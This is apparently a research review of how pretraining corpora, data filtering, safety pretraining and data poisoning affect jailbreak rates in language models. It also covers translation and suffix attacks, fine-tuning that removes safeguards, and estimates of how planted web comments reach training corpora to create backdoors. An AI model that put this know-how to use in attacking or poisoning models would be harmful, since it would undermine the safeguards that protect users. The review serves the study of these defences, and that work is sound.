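| Sample size (Schmidt and colleagues) | No prediction for new forms of input | More examples of each form help; spreading a fixed number more thinly may not |
| Mismatched generalisation (Wei and colleagues) | More jailbreaks in forms the model has newly learned to understand | Fewer jailbreaks in the forms covered, with little effect on competing objectives |
| Surviving responses (Su and colleagues) | More jailbreaks if the new text adds ways of answering harmful requests | Some benefit from varied safe responses, limited by the cost of writing them |
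| Mixture of components (Wolf and colleagues) | Little benefit from diluting harmful sources with harmless ones | Attackers need longer prompts, unless training also makes bad behaviour more distinct |

The transfer hypothesis predicts the opposite of mismatched generalisation in the first column. If broad pretraining leads a model to represent requests by meaning, then a model trained on more languages and formats should refuse more reliably in forms that its safety data omits. The most direct test would give identical safety training to models pretrained on corpora of different breadth, then measure ASR separately for forms that the safety data covers and forms that it omits. If ASR rose with broader pretraining only in the omitted forms, the result would favour mismatched generalisation. If it fell in those forms, the result would favour transfer.

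Such a test also has to measure comprehension. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave almost no harmful answers to encoded requests because it could not read them, and a model trained on a narrow corpus could have a low attack success rate for the same reason. Including harmless requests in each form would show whether a model is refusing or failing to understand.

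## Does the choice of pretraining corpus change how often a model is jailbroken?

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing so far to a controlled comparison of pretraining corpora. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, they gave the same safety training to models pretrained on 25 different corpora. The choice of corpus appeared to affect how often jailbreaks succeeded, but had little effect on which ones succeeded. They did not measure how diverse each corpus was, so their results don't show whether diversity helps.

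### The 25-recipe experiment

The models came from DataDecide, a public collection from the research institute Ai2. For each of 25 data recipes, it includes models with 1 billion parameters, all with the same architecture and trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The recipes start from public datasets (C4, DCLM, Dolma, Falcon and FineWeb) and differ in their filtering, deduplication and mixing.

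DataDecide pretrained each model three times with different random seeds, which set the model's starting parameters and the order in which it reads the text. Chang and colleagues then put each of the 75 pretrained models through the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) twice, changing only the order of the training examples. This gave 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

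The jailbreak test used 3,212 prompts, with 2,000 from the evaluation set of WildJailbreak, a public collection of disguised requests, and 1,212 from HarmBench. Each HarmBench prompt wraps one of 300 harmful requests in one of 91 human-written attack templates. Chang and colleagues dropped test prompts that overlapped heavily with the training data. They collected 20 responses per prompt from every model, about 9.6 million in total, and used WildGuard, an automated judge, to label refusals. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of coherent responses that WildGuard did not label as refusals.

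### How much of the difference comes from the recipe?

Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in attack success rate among the 150 models to the recipe (95% interval 12% to 70%), 32% to the particular pretraining run (16% to 59%), and 19% to the order of the later training examples (11% to 37%). The recipe has the largest estimated share, but the intervals overlap so much that it may not be the largest influence.

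Much of the recipe's share of the variance comes from one corpus. One of the DCLM recipes keeps only the 3% of documents that a classifier for educational text rated highest. Its models had an average ASR of 66.4%, while the other 24 recipes ranged from 46.4% to 57.6%. Without this corpus, the recipe's share would be about 28%, according to a rough recalculation that uses the published recipe averages and leaves the other two parts of the variance unchanged. The influence of this one corpus helps explain why the interval reaches as low as 12%.

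The recipe's share of the variance also depends on the judge. When Chang and colleagues used a different automated judge, Qwen3Guard, the recipe's share fell to 23% (4% to 37%) and the pretraining run's rose to 49%. When they counted only responses on which the two judges agreed, the recipe's share was 38% and the pretraining run's was 39%. On harmless prompts, the recipe explained 12% of the variance in refusals and the pretraining run 72%, so over-refusal depended mostly on chance differences between runs.

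### The judge roughly doubled the attack success rate

Two authors checked WildGuard by labelling 400 responses from the 150 models without seeing its labels. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they counted 29.7% of responses as compliance, while WildGuard counted 54.9%. WildGuard flagged 97.7% of the responses they labelled as compliance, but they confirmed only 52.8% of the responses it flagged.

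Chang and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each ASR by the share of flagged responses that people had confirmed, which was 55.3% for WildJailbreak prompts and 48.4% for HarmBench prompts. This lowered the average ASR across all models from 52.8% to 27.8% (interval 23.0% to 32.4%). The corrected recipe averages ranged from 24.6% to 34.7%, and the same DCLM recipe was still highest.

The correction applies the same two factors to every recipe, so it changes the overall level much more than the ranking. If WildGuard made more false alarms on one recipe's models than on another's, the corrected figures would still show a false difference between the recipes, which is the problem Chouldechova and colleagues described. A statistical test found no sign of this (p = 0.32), but with only about 16 labelled responses per recipe, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

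### Do broader recipes do better or worse?

The published information is not enough to rank the recipes by diversity, so the study does not test diversity. Some pairs of recipes differ by a single change, such as dropping one source or keeping only the documents that a quality classifier rated highest, and these pairs come closest to a comparison of breadth. The table gives average ASR by WildGuard's uncorrected count.

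| Starting recipe | Change | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | Drop code | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| Dolma 1.7 | Drop maths and code | 54.5% | 51.9% |
| Dolma 1.7 | Drop Reddit | 54.5% | 53.8% |
| Dolma 1.7 | Drop Flan (tasks written as instructions) | 54.5% | 50.8% |
| Falcon+CC | Keep the top 20% by quality | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| Falcon+CC | Keep the top 10% by quality | 54.9% | 46.4% |
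| DCLM-Baseline | Keep the top 20% by quality | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Keep the top 10% by quality | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Keep the top 10% by educational rating | 48.7% | 52.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Keep the top 3% by educational rating | 48.7% | 66.4% |

Dropping a source from Dolma lowered ASR in all four cases, but the falls of 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points are small enough to be chance, so they don't establish that narrower corpora are safer. Each average comes from six models and has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2.5. All four falls are also measured from the same full Dolma average, so an unusually high result for that recipe would make all four alternatives look safer.

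Only two of the changes are large compared with this error, and they moved ASR in opposite directions even though both discard most of the documents. Keeping the top 10% of Falcon+CC lowered ASR by 8.5 points, while keeping the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline by educational rating raised it by 17.7. Discarding documents does not always make a corpus less diverse, since a filter that removes repetitive advertising could leave a more varied collection. These filters are meant to select for quality or educational value, not to remove harmful text.

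DataDecide also mixed DCLM-Baseline with Dolma in three proportions. The mixtures had ASRs between 52.1% and 53.0%, higher than DCLM-Baseline (48.7%) and lower than Dolma 1.7 (54.5%). Combining the two sources therefore had no obvious effect beyond averaging their ASRs.

### Comparing recipes with one model each

Pretraining is expensive, so a study of training data may have only one model per corpus. The 150 models show how unreliable such a comparison is. Differences between pretraining runs have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and differences from the order of later training examples add 2.1. A single model therefore misses its recipe's true average by a typical amount of

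$$\sqrt{2.7^2 + 2.1^2} \approx 3.4$$

points, or 3.44 with unrounded figures. The difference between two single models contains two such errors, so its standard error is $\sqrt{2} \times 3.44 \approx 4.9$ points. That is more than the 3.5-point standard deviation of the recipe averages themselves.

The true gap between two randomly chosen recipes is typically $\sqrt{2} \times 3.5$, also about 4.9 points. The noise is therefore as large as the difference the comparison is meant to detect. If the noise and the true gap were both normally distributed, the two models would come out in the wrong order a quarter of the time. Chang and colleagues compared every possible pair of single models with the six-model averages and found that 23.4% of the comparisons reversed the order. For recipes at least 2 points apart, 14.8% did.

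Repeating the later training is cheaper than repeating pretraining, but it helps less. The standard error of a recipe's average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B\,n_P}},$$

where $n_B$ is the number of pretraining runs, $n_P$ is the number of times each one goes through later training, and $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_P$ are the two standard deviations above. Four rounds of later training on one pretrained model give an error of 2.93 points, because they leave the first term unchanged. Three pretraining runs with one round each give 1.99. Getting the error down to 1 point would take about 12 pretraining runs per recipe. These figures come from models with 1 billion parameters and may differ for larger ones, but they are a good reason to distrust a gap of a few points between two corpora when each has only one model.

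### Which jailbreaks work depends mostly on the run

Two models can have the same ASR but fail on different prompts. To compare them prompt by prompt, Chang and colleagues calculated each model's non-refusal rate on every prompt and correlated these rates between models. With only 20 responses per prompt, even two identical models would disagree slightly by chance. Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$ removes this effect. Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the models' reliabilities, which measure how consistent each model's rates are across its own responses. For example, a correlation of 0.930 between two models with reliabilities of 0.945 becomes 0.984.

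| What two models share | Correlation across all prompts | Correlation after removing template and request effects | Chance that a reliable jailbreak on one also works reliably on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75.0% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 0.421 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.365 | 58.7% |

Two copies of one pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts. A new run on the same data lowered the correlation between the models' failures by 0.173, and also changing the recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. This pattern held in all 25 recipes. In the table, a reliable jailbreak is one that worked at least 90% of the time.

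The correlations in the first column are high partly because some templates work on nearly every model and some requests are easy for every model to refuse. For the HarmBench prompts, Chang and colleagues estimated and subtracted the effects of each template and each request. The remaining correlation reflects the effects of particular pairings of template and request, and it was more than twice as high for models from the same run as for models that shared only a recipe.

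Which prompts jailbreak a model depends partly on chance, so a developer cannot fully reproduce its weaknesses by rerunning the same code with the same seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, with the same starting parameters and the same order of text. The average correlation across these runs was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs from different seeds on the same data. The runs differ because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny rounding differences grow during training.

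This affects how far the results of a jailbreak test on one model apply to others. The attack template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of pairs after a new round of later training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. Someone who finds that role-play is the best attack on one model has learned more about that model than about its corpus.

The recipe does have some effect on which prompts work. Chang and colleagues used the prompts that worked on a new model to identify its recipe from among the 25, and they were right in 24 of 50 cases, compared with about two expected from guessing. The 3% educational recipe was again unusual. Its models had a correlation of 0.647 with models from other recipes, compared with 0.794 between separate runs of the same recipe.

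If broader pretraining creates new gaps in safety training, as mismatched generalisation implies, it should change which prompts jailbreak the model. The recipe had only a small effect, so there is little sign of this. However, Chang and colleagues did not choose their prompts to test unusual languages or formats, where such gaps should be easiest to find.

### Changing the safety data instead

Chang and colleagues took the models from three pretraining runs on DCLM-Baseline and replaced the safety examples in SFT, leaving DPO unchanged. The original 110,800 examples came from three sources, including WildJailbreak's training data. The replacement set had the same number of examples, drawn from five other public datasets, and the same number of refusals of harmful prompts (52,123).

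Chang and colleagues expected attacks to succeed more often, but the ASR on DCLM-Baseline, measured by WildGuard, fell from 49% to 25%. It also fell on two mixtures of DCLM-Baseline and Dolma, from 52.3% to 36.4% on one and from 52.1% to 38.2% on the other. The 24-point drop on DCLM-Baseline is larger than the 20-point range among the 25 recipes.

The true drop may be much smaller, because WildGuard appears to have been more accurate on the new models. In a separate check of 200 responses, people confirmed 75.9% of those it flagged. Multiplying the new models' 25% ASR by this share gives a corrected ASR of about 19%. For the original models, people confirmed 52.8% of flagged responses across all 25 recipes, which gives a corrected ASR of about 26%, so the drop is only 7 points. Using the 74.8% confirmed for DCLM-Baseline alone would put the original ASR at about 37%, but that share comes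 from only ten flagged responses.

Replacing the safety data also changed which jailbreaks worked. Models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data had a correlation of 0.558, compared with 0.814 for models from different runs with the same safety data. Most of the change was on WildJailbreak prompts, where the correlation was 0.390, compared with 0.821 on HarmBench prompts. This is consistent with only the original set having included WildJailbreak examples. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the finding that the pretraining run matters more than the data therefore holds only when the safety data stays the same.

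The replacement set drew on five sources instead of three, but the extra variety was not the only difference that could have changed the ASR. The original included 10,087 refusals of harmless prompts and 225 harmful responses, and the replacement had neither. The wording and types of request also came from different datasets.

### Corpus size and capability in released models

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 small models that various companies and research groups had already released. The models came from 15 families and had 135 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers used 70 harmful questions and 12 kinds of attack. In 61% of the models, the average attack success rate (ASR) was above 40%. When asked directly, without a jailbreak, 37.3% of the models answered more than half of the harmful questions.

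Wang and colleagues looked for model features associated with lower attack success rates. Models with larger training corpora were more resistant to simple attacks, but no more resistant to advanced ones. They credit the larger corpus for this improvement, but their comparison cannot show that it was the cause.

The effect of the pretraining corpus is hard to isolate, mainly because developers change several things at once. Suppose a company trained one model on 1 trillion tokens with very little safety training, and a later one on 10 trillion tokens with a great deal of it. The later model would resist simple attacks better even if the extra pretraining text did nothing. Wang and colleagues' results show that training after pretraining can matter a lot. In most cases, models that had only SFT were 10% to 40% more robust than their counterparts that also had DPO.

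The 59 models also provide less evidence than 59 independent models would, because models from the same family often share training data and methods. With only 15 families, one or two careful developers could account for much of the correlation. The number of tokens also doesn't measure how varied the training data is, only how much of it there is.

A larger or better corpus could also affect the attack success rate by making the model more capable. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs and found that more capable targets were generally harder to jailbreak. The exceptions were four early Llama models, which were more robust than their capability predicted.

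The DataDecide models show a similar tendency. Recipes whose models scored higher on ten standard benchmarks had a lower ASR on average. The correlation was −0.41, but Chang and colleagues did not calculate an interval for it, and the 3% educational recipe may strongly influence it. On DCLM-Baseline, with the same safety training throughout, ASR fell from 78.4% for models with 150 million parameters to 70.3% at 300 million and 49.1% at 1 billion. The larger models were also pretrained for longer, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Still, ASR fell by almost 30 points without any change in the mix of sources, so a study of diversity needs to compare models of similar capability.

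## Does removing harmful text from pretraining make a model safer?

The filters in Chang and colleagues' recipes select for quality or educational value, but other researchers have removed text because it was harmful. Their results depend on the kind of harm. Models trained without a technical subject, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon, could not answer questions about it and were slow to relearn it, but models trained without abusive language were harder to steer away from abuse. Some developers therefore keep harmful text but rewrite or label it.

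### Removing a subject

The case for removal is that a jailbreak cannot extract information that a model never learned. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers cannot monitor requests or screen replies, and users can retrain the model to undo its safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that such retraining consistently defeats existing safeguards within several hundred steps.

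*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text about biology relevant to weapons. It tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on topics such as virology. Experts wrote the questions to be harmless in themselves, but so that correct answers would suggest more dangerous knowledge.

The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two keywords from a list that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. This stage takes little compute, and about 92% of the pretraining documents pass it unflagged. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which of the flagged documents to remove.

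The stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the keywords flagged. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a final training phase, which used more specialised text. The weaker version used the classifier in that final phase and removed 4.96%. The classifier therefore kept almost half of the documents flagged in that phase, so a keyword filter probably discards a lot of ordinary science.

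O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering kept WMDP-Bio scores low and caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. When they tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on biology text related to weapons, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best existing methods applied after pretraining. However, the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on a test where guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a fairly modest amount of knowledge. The result may not hold for a model that would otherwise have expert knowledge.

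When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing knowledge in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and reason about them. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, gave some protection against this. No defence in the study withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information.

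Removing a subject makes a corpus less diverse, so narrower data is safer in this case. The benefit comes from removing that particular subject, and removing 8% of documents at random would not have had the same effect. The experiment also provides more evidence about knowledge than about refusals, because O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions.

### Removing individual words

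A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

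A classifier labelled each token in a corpus of educational web pages as medical or not. In one version of the method, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, called token removal, a placeholder replaced the medical tokens, so the model could not read them either.

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The 1/7,000 figure is probably less certain than it looks. If training data grew in proportion to model size, the smallest model used roughly 1/1,000 of the largest one's computing power, so the estimate seems to extrapolate beyond the models that were trained.

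The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology but no worse in other subjects. When asked common health questions, they sometimes gave fluent answers that were completely false. If an attack success rate (ASR) counts every non-refusal as a success, a filtered model could give a wrong answer to every harmful request and have an ASR of 100%, even though the answers would be useless to an attacker.

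Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text it took to retrain the models to the unfiltered model's level. They compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to erase a subject from a model after pretraining. The 1.8-billion-parameter model needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents, reported a tenfold advantage. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and methods for comparison, so it is hard to say how much protection document filtering adds in general.

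Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering makes refusals harder to teach, since a model has to recognise a subject to decline questions about it. They trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. After token removal, the model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. After document filtering, it over-refused severely, declining ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

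They suggest that the task was easy after token removal because the model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. They cite as evidence that the filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a whole subject, but would find it hard to make it refuse only parts of it.

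Even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Setting the classifier to remove more text compensated for this in larger models, but somewhat reduced their other abilities.

### The case for keeping toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a model needs to see toxic language in order to avoid it. Their explanation concerns how a model represents concepts internally. As it processes text, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as

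$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert,$$

where $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 in the concept's direction. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to every other and 1 if it coincides with another. Three concepts spread as evenly as possible in two dimensions would each score 0.5.

If toxicity is highly entangled with unrelated concepts, pushing the model away from it disturbs those concepts too. In Li and colleagues' toy network, which had 12 features but only four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data started out more entangled than the rest. Adding more examples of them brought their entanglement down towards the average.

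The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model design with about 1 billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained versions of it on mixtures of C4, a cleaned web corpus, and posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the data. They trained two models on each mixture. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so adding 4chan posts increased both the diversity of the data and its total size, which grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

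To measure how well each model represented toxicity, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations as input. Each probe used one attention head, a small component of the model, to decide whether a text was toxic. Probes on the model with 25% 4chan data were more accurate on average, but only by about one percentage point (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18). This model also had more heads whose probes were very accurate, which matters more for steering.

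The steering method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activations of the 30 chosen heads away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. The table shows toxicity, loss (the model's error in predicting ordinary text), and results on a jailbreak test. Lower is better in every column.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity (0–100) | Loss | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 80% |
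| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | – |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 46% |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 | 82% |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 | – |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 | 38.5% |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic. Weak steering cut its toxicity by about two thirds but barely affected the model trained only on C4, and it increased loss by the same amount in both. The advantage was largest with 10% 4chan and shrank at higher proportions. When Li and colleagues used DPO instead of steering, toxicity was 27.5 with the 4chan data and 38.9 with clean data. With supervised fine-tuning, the difference was small (37.6 against 39.3).

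### Does lower toxicity mean fewer jailbreaks?

The last column of the table shows the results of an attack that adds a computer-optimised string of characters to each of 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about equally often on both models. With strong steering, its success rate was 7.5 points lower on the model trained on 4chan, and Li and colleagues suggest that toxic pretraining can make models more resistant to such attacks.

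The evidence for this is weak. With 200 requests per model, the 7.5-point difference has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so it could be due to chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's language more, with a loss of 3.23 compared with 2.88, so some attacks may have failed because the model was writing less coherently.

Even if the difference is real, toxicity is a poor guide to jailbreak resistance. Between the two strongly steered models, toxicity differed by 87% and ASR by only 16%. The toxicity scores come from Perspective API, an automated tool that rates how abusive a text is. It would give a low score to polite, accurate instructions for a crime, which are what a jailbreak is meant to obtain.

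The same distinction helps reconcile these results with the success of removing medical or biological text. Rathi and Radford point out that a filtered model has still seen most of the words in a toxic sentence, only in other contexts. It can therefore produce abuse, but it has had less training in recognising it. By contrast, a model that has never been trained on text about a laboratory procedure is unlikely to reconstruct it from ordinary words. Removal is therefore better suited to harms that depend on specialised knowledge than to harms such as harassment or fraud, which mostly require ordinary language.

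### Do large models need filtered data at all?

Most developers filter web text for quality as well as safety. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that large models may do better without quality filters. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of the sample. The loosest filter kept half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%.

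The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best with the unfiltered sample after enough passes through the data. Mohri and colleagues then added documents with their words in random order, which hurt the small model but eventually improved the larger ones in most cases. Adding strings of random letters did little lasting harm to large models.

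These results apply when computing power is plentiful and data is scarce. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so training repeated them many times. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a much larger archive of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter could become best at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations.

The study measured how well the models predicted clean text and answered benchmark questions, but did not test refusals or jailbreaks. The junk text was also meaningless, whereas a model can learn from harmful text and repeat it. The study therefore weakens one reason for filtering, the belief that poor text always makes a model less capable, but provides no evidence that unfiltered models are as safe. A developer could stop filtering for quality and still remove text about dangerous subjects.

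### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to keep the information in harmful web pages while changing what a model learns from them. They first used language models and a classifier to score each page for harm from 0 to 5. They then made four kinds of change:

- A language model rewrote harmful pages so that they explained the context and the risks. It used 12 different prompts, with formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures, and produced more than 100 billion tokens.
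- The worst pages, with scores of 4 or 5, became conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. The speakers had varied names and occupations.
- Some of these conversations became articles that teach the same moral lesson.
- Harmful text that stayed in the corpus carried a special tag. While writing a reply, the model can then consider several continuations and drop those most likely to lead to the tag, a method called SafeBeam.

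A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way had an ASR of 8.4% on safety benchmarks, compared with 38.8% for ordinary pretraining. Its scores on general benchmarks did not fall, though it refused somewhat more harmless requests. The difference in ASR alone doesn't show whether diversity mattered, because the new corpus contained not only more formats but also far more refusals and explanations of harm. Training on that many refusals might have lowered ASR even if they were all in a single format.

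In a later study by the same research group, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when these changes begin. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained on the rewritten and tagged text from the start. Two others were trained on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training. A fourth was trained only on safe text, which amounts to removing all harmful material.

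Immediately after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely of the four to continue the beginning of a harmful text in a harmful way under ordinary sampling. This supports the argument that a model needs some exposure to harmful material, at least in a form that explains the harm.

Sam and colleagues also tested the models after instruction and safety training, and again after fine-tuning them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Fine-tuning on harmless data like this can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest ASR at each stage.

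| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction and safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless fine-tuning on maths | 20% | 0% |
| Attack with optimised suffixes | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The differences between starting points were clearest after the maths fine-tuning, so changes to pretraining data may matter more once a model has been adapted for another use. Sam and colleagues also describe the original *Safety Pretraining* models as much more robust than ordinary models after fine-tuning on harmless data.

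In the jailbreak test, timing made no noticeable difference to the success of optimised suffixes under ordinary sampling. With SafeBeam, starting at 20% or 60% helped, but a different starting point worked best on plain harmful requests. A developer who chose a schedule by testing only plain requests could therefore choose the wrong one for resisting attacks.

Models that started on the rewritten text later also saw less of it, so timing and volume changed together. Sam and colleagues argue that volume cannot be the whole explanation, because more of this text did not consistently make models safer. However, the error ranges for attack success rate appear to cover only repeated sampling of responses, so small differences between schedules could come from variation between pretraining runs.

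General ability changed little. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% for the model that started at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% with safe text only. Starting earlier slightly reduced over-refusal with ordinary sampling but increased it somewhat with SafeBeam.

### A separate channel for instructions

Tags share the ordinary stream of text with everything a user types, so an attacker can try to outweigh them. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe the problem with a simplified model of a corpus that has several sources, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. If $c$ is the text so far, $w$ a possible next token and $s$ a source, the model's prediction is

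$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_s P(s \mid c)\,P(w \mid c, s).$$

The factor $P(s \mid c)$ is the model's estimate of which source the text comes from, and whoever writes the prompt can change it. Wolf and colleagues' theorem describes the same weakness, because each sentence of a prompt can shift the model towards its badly behaved component.

Conditional pretraining supplies $s$ directly. Castillo and colleagues built a 3-billion-parameter model with a second input that describes the upcoming text using 844 features, such as topic and style. The part of the model that generates text can read this input, but the text cannot change it. The model learned to rely on the features during pretraining because they helped it predict what came next. A developer can then set them to steer the output.

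In a test of the method, the model was steered towards a concept while another language model wrote suffixes designed to suppress it. Across 50 concepts, the steered model kept 92% of its original score for expressing the concept. Two stronger open models, steered by a simple instruction in the prompt, kept 26% and 19%. Neither had been trained specifically to follow steering instructions, so the comparison favours the new method. An older model of similar size, fine-tuned to follow such instructions, kept 85%.

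The gap was wider against stronger attacks. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning defeated the steering for 2 of 37 concepts in the new model and 21 of 47 in the fine-tuned one. When an attacker could use the model's parameters to optimise inputs, the new model kept 81% of its score and the fine-tuned one kept between 33% and 42%. A smaller version with 400 million parameters also did better than an ordinary model of nearly the same size trained on the same data, which suggests the design itself helped.

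These tests showed that a chosen concept stays in the output when an attacker tries to remove it. They didn't measure whether the model complies with harmful requests, and a refusal might not hold up in the same way. Attacks that changed the model's internal activations weakened the steering about as much as they weakened other methods. Whoever controls the channel can steer the model, so the design offers less protection once anyone can download the parameters and set the features themselves.

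### Text planted by attackers

Anyone who can put text on the web might deliberately plant harmful material for future models to learn from, a practice called data poisoning. One goal is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. A 2025 study by Souly and others found that about 250 planted documents were enough to create one, whatever the size of the model or the corpus. If so, developers cannot rely on a larger or more varied corpus to dilute planted text.

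That result assumes that the documents reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often they would. They considered text that outsiders can add to ordinary web pages through public comments, and simulated the process without posting anything on real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of a large sample of pages. When they replaced existing comments with planted text, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text. Of the affected documents, 5.5% then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these gives

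$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

so about 0.13% of attempts would end up in the corpus. This is a small share, but with a web archive of billions of pages it leaves room for far more than 250 documents. By comparison, all of Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public corpus. The estimate may be too high, because Graf and colleagues could not see every protection against automated posting that websites use.

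They also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on corpora containing small amounts of planted text that favoured one company over a rival. When planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning on clean data, the figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. The largest model thus kept about 14% of the effect, while the smallest kept about 40%. Later training may therefore remove much of this kind of bias, but the experiment measured a preference between companies, not vulnerability to jailbreaks. A backdoor may be more persistent, because ordinary training examples rarely contain its trigger.

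Rewriting a corpus with a language model removed some kinds of planted text, such as strings of nonsense, but preserved about two thirds of the false claims written in natural language. The methods used in *Safety Pretraining* may therefore not remove planted claims. Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately from the main text of a page and checking for comments added between web crawls.

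By their figures, about 2.4% of attempts would reach the corpus if the web text were not filtered for format, language and quality, roughly 18 times as many as with those filters.

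## What happens in languages and formats that safety training did not cover?

Languages are the clearest natural test of mismatched generalisation, because web text covers many languages while safety data is mostly English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey of 144 safety datasets, 113 of which were only in English.

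The best-known result dates from 2023, when Yong and others translated harmful English prompts and gave them to GPT-4. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that the attack succeeded 79% of the time in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, and less than 15% of the time in high-resource languages. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models differ widely.

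### Current open models

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared open models on 200 English requests from HarmBench and on versions of those requests in up to 60 languages. A language model made these versions by replacing the harmful terms in each request with labelled blanks, translating the rest, and filling the blanks with new terms in the target language. Filling the same blanks with harmless terms gave matching prompts for measuring over-refusal.

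| Model | ASR, original English | ASR, translated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
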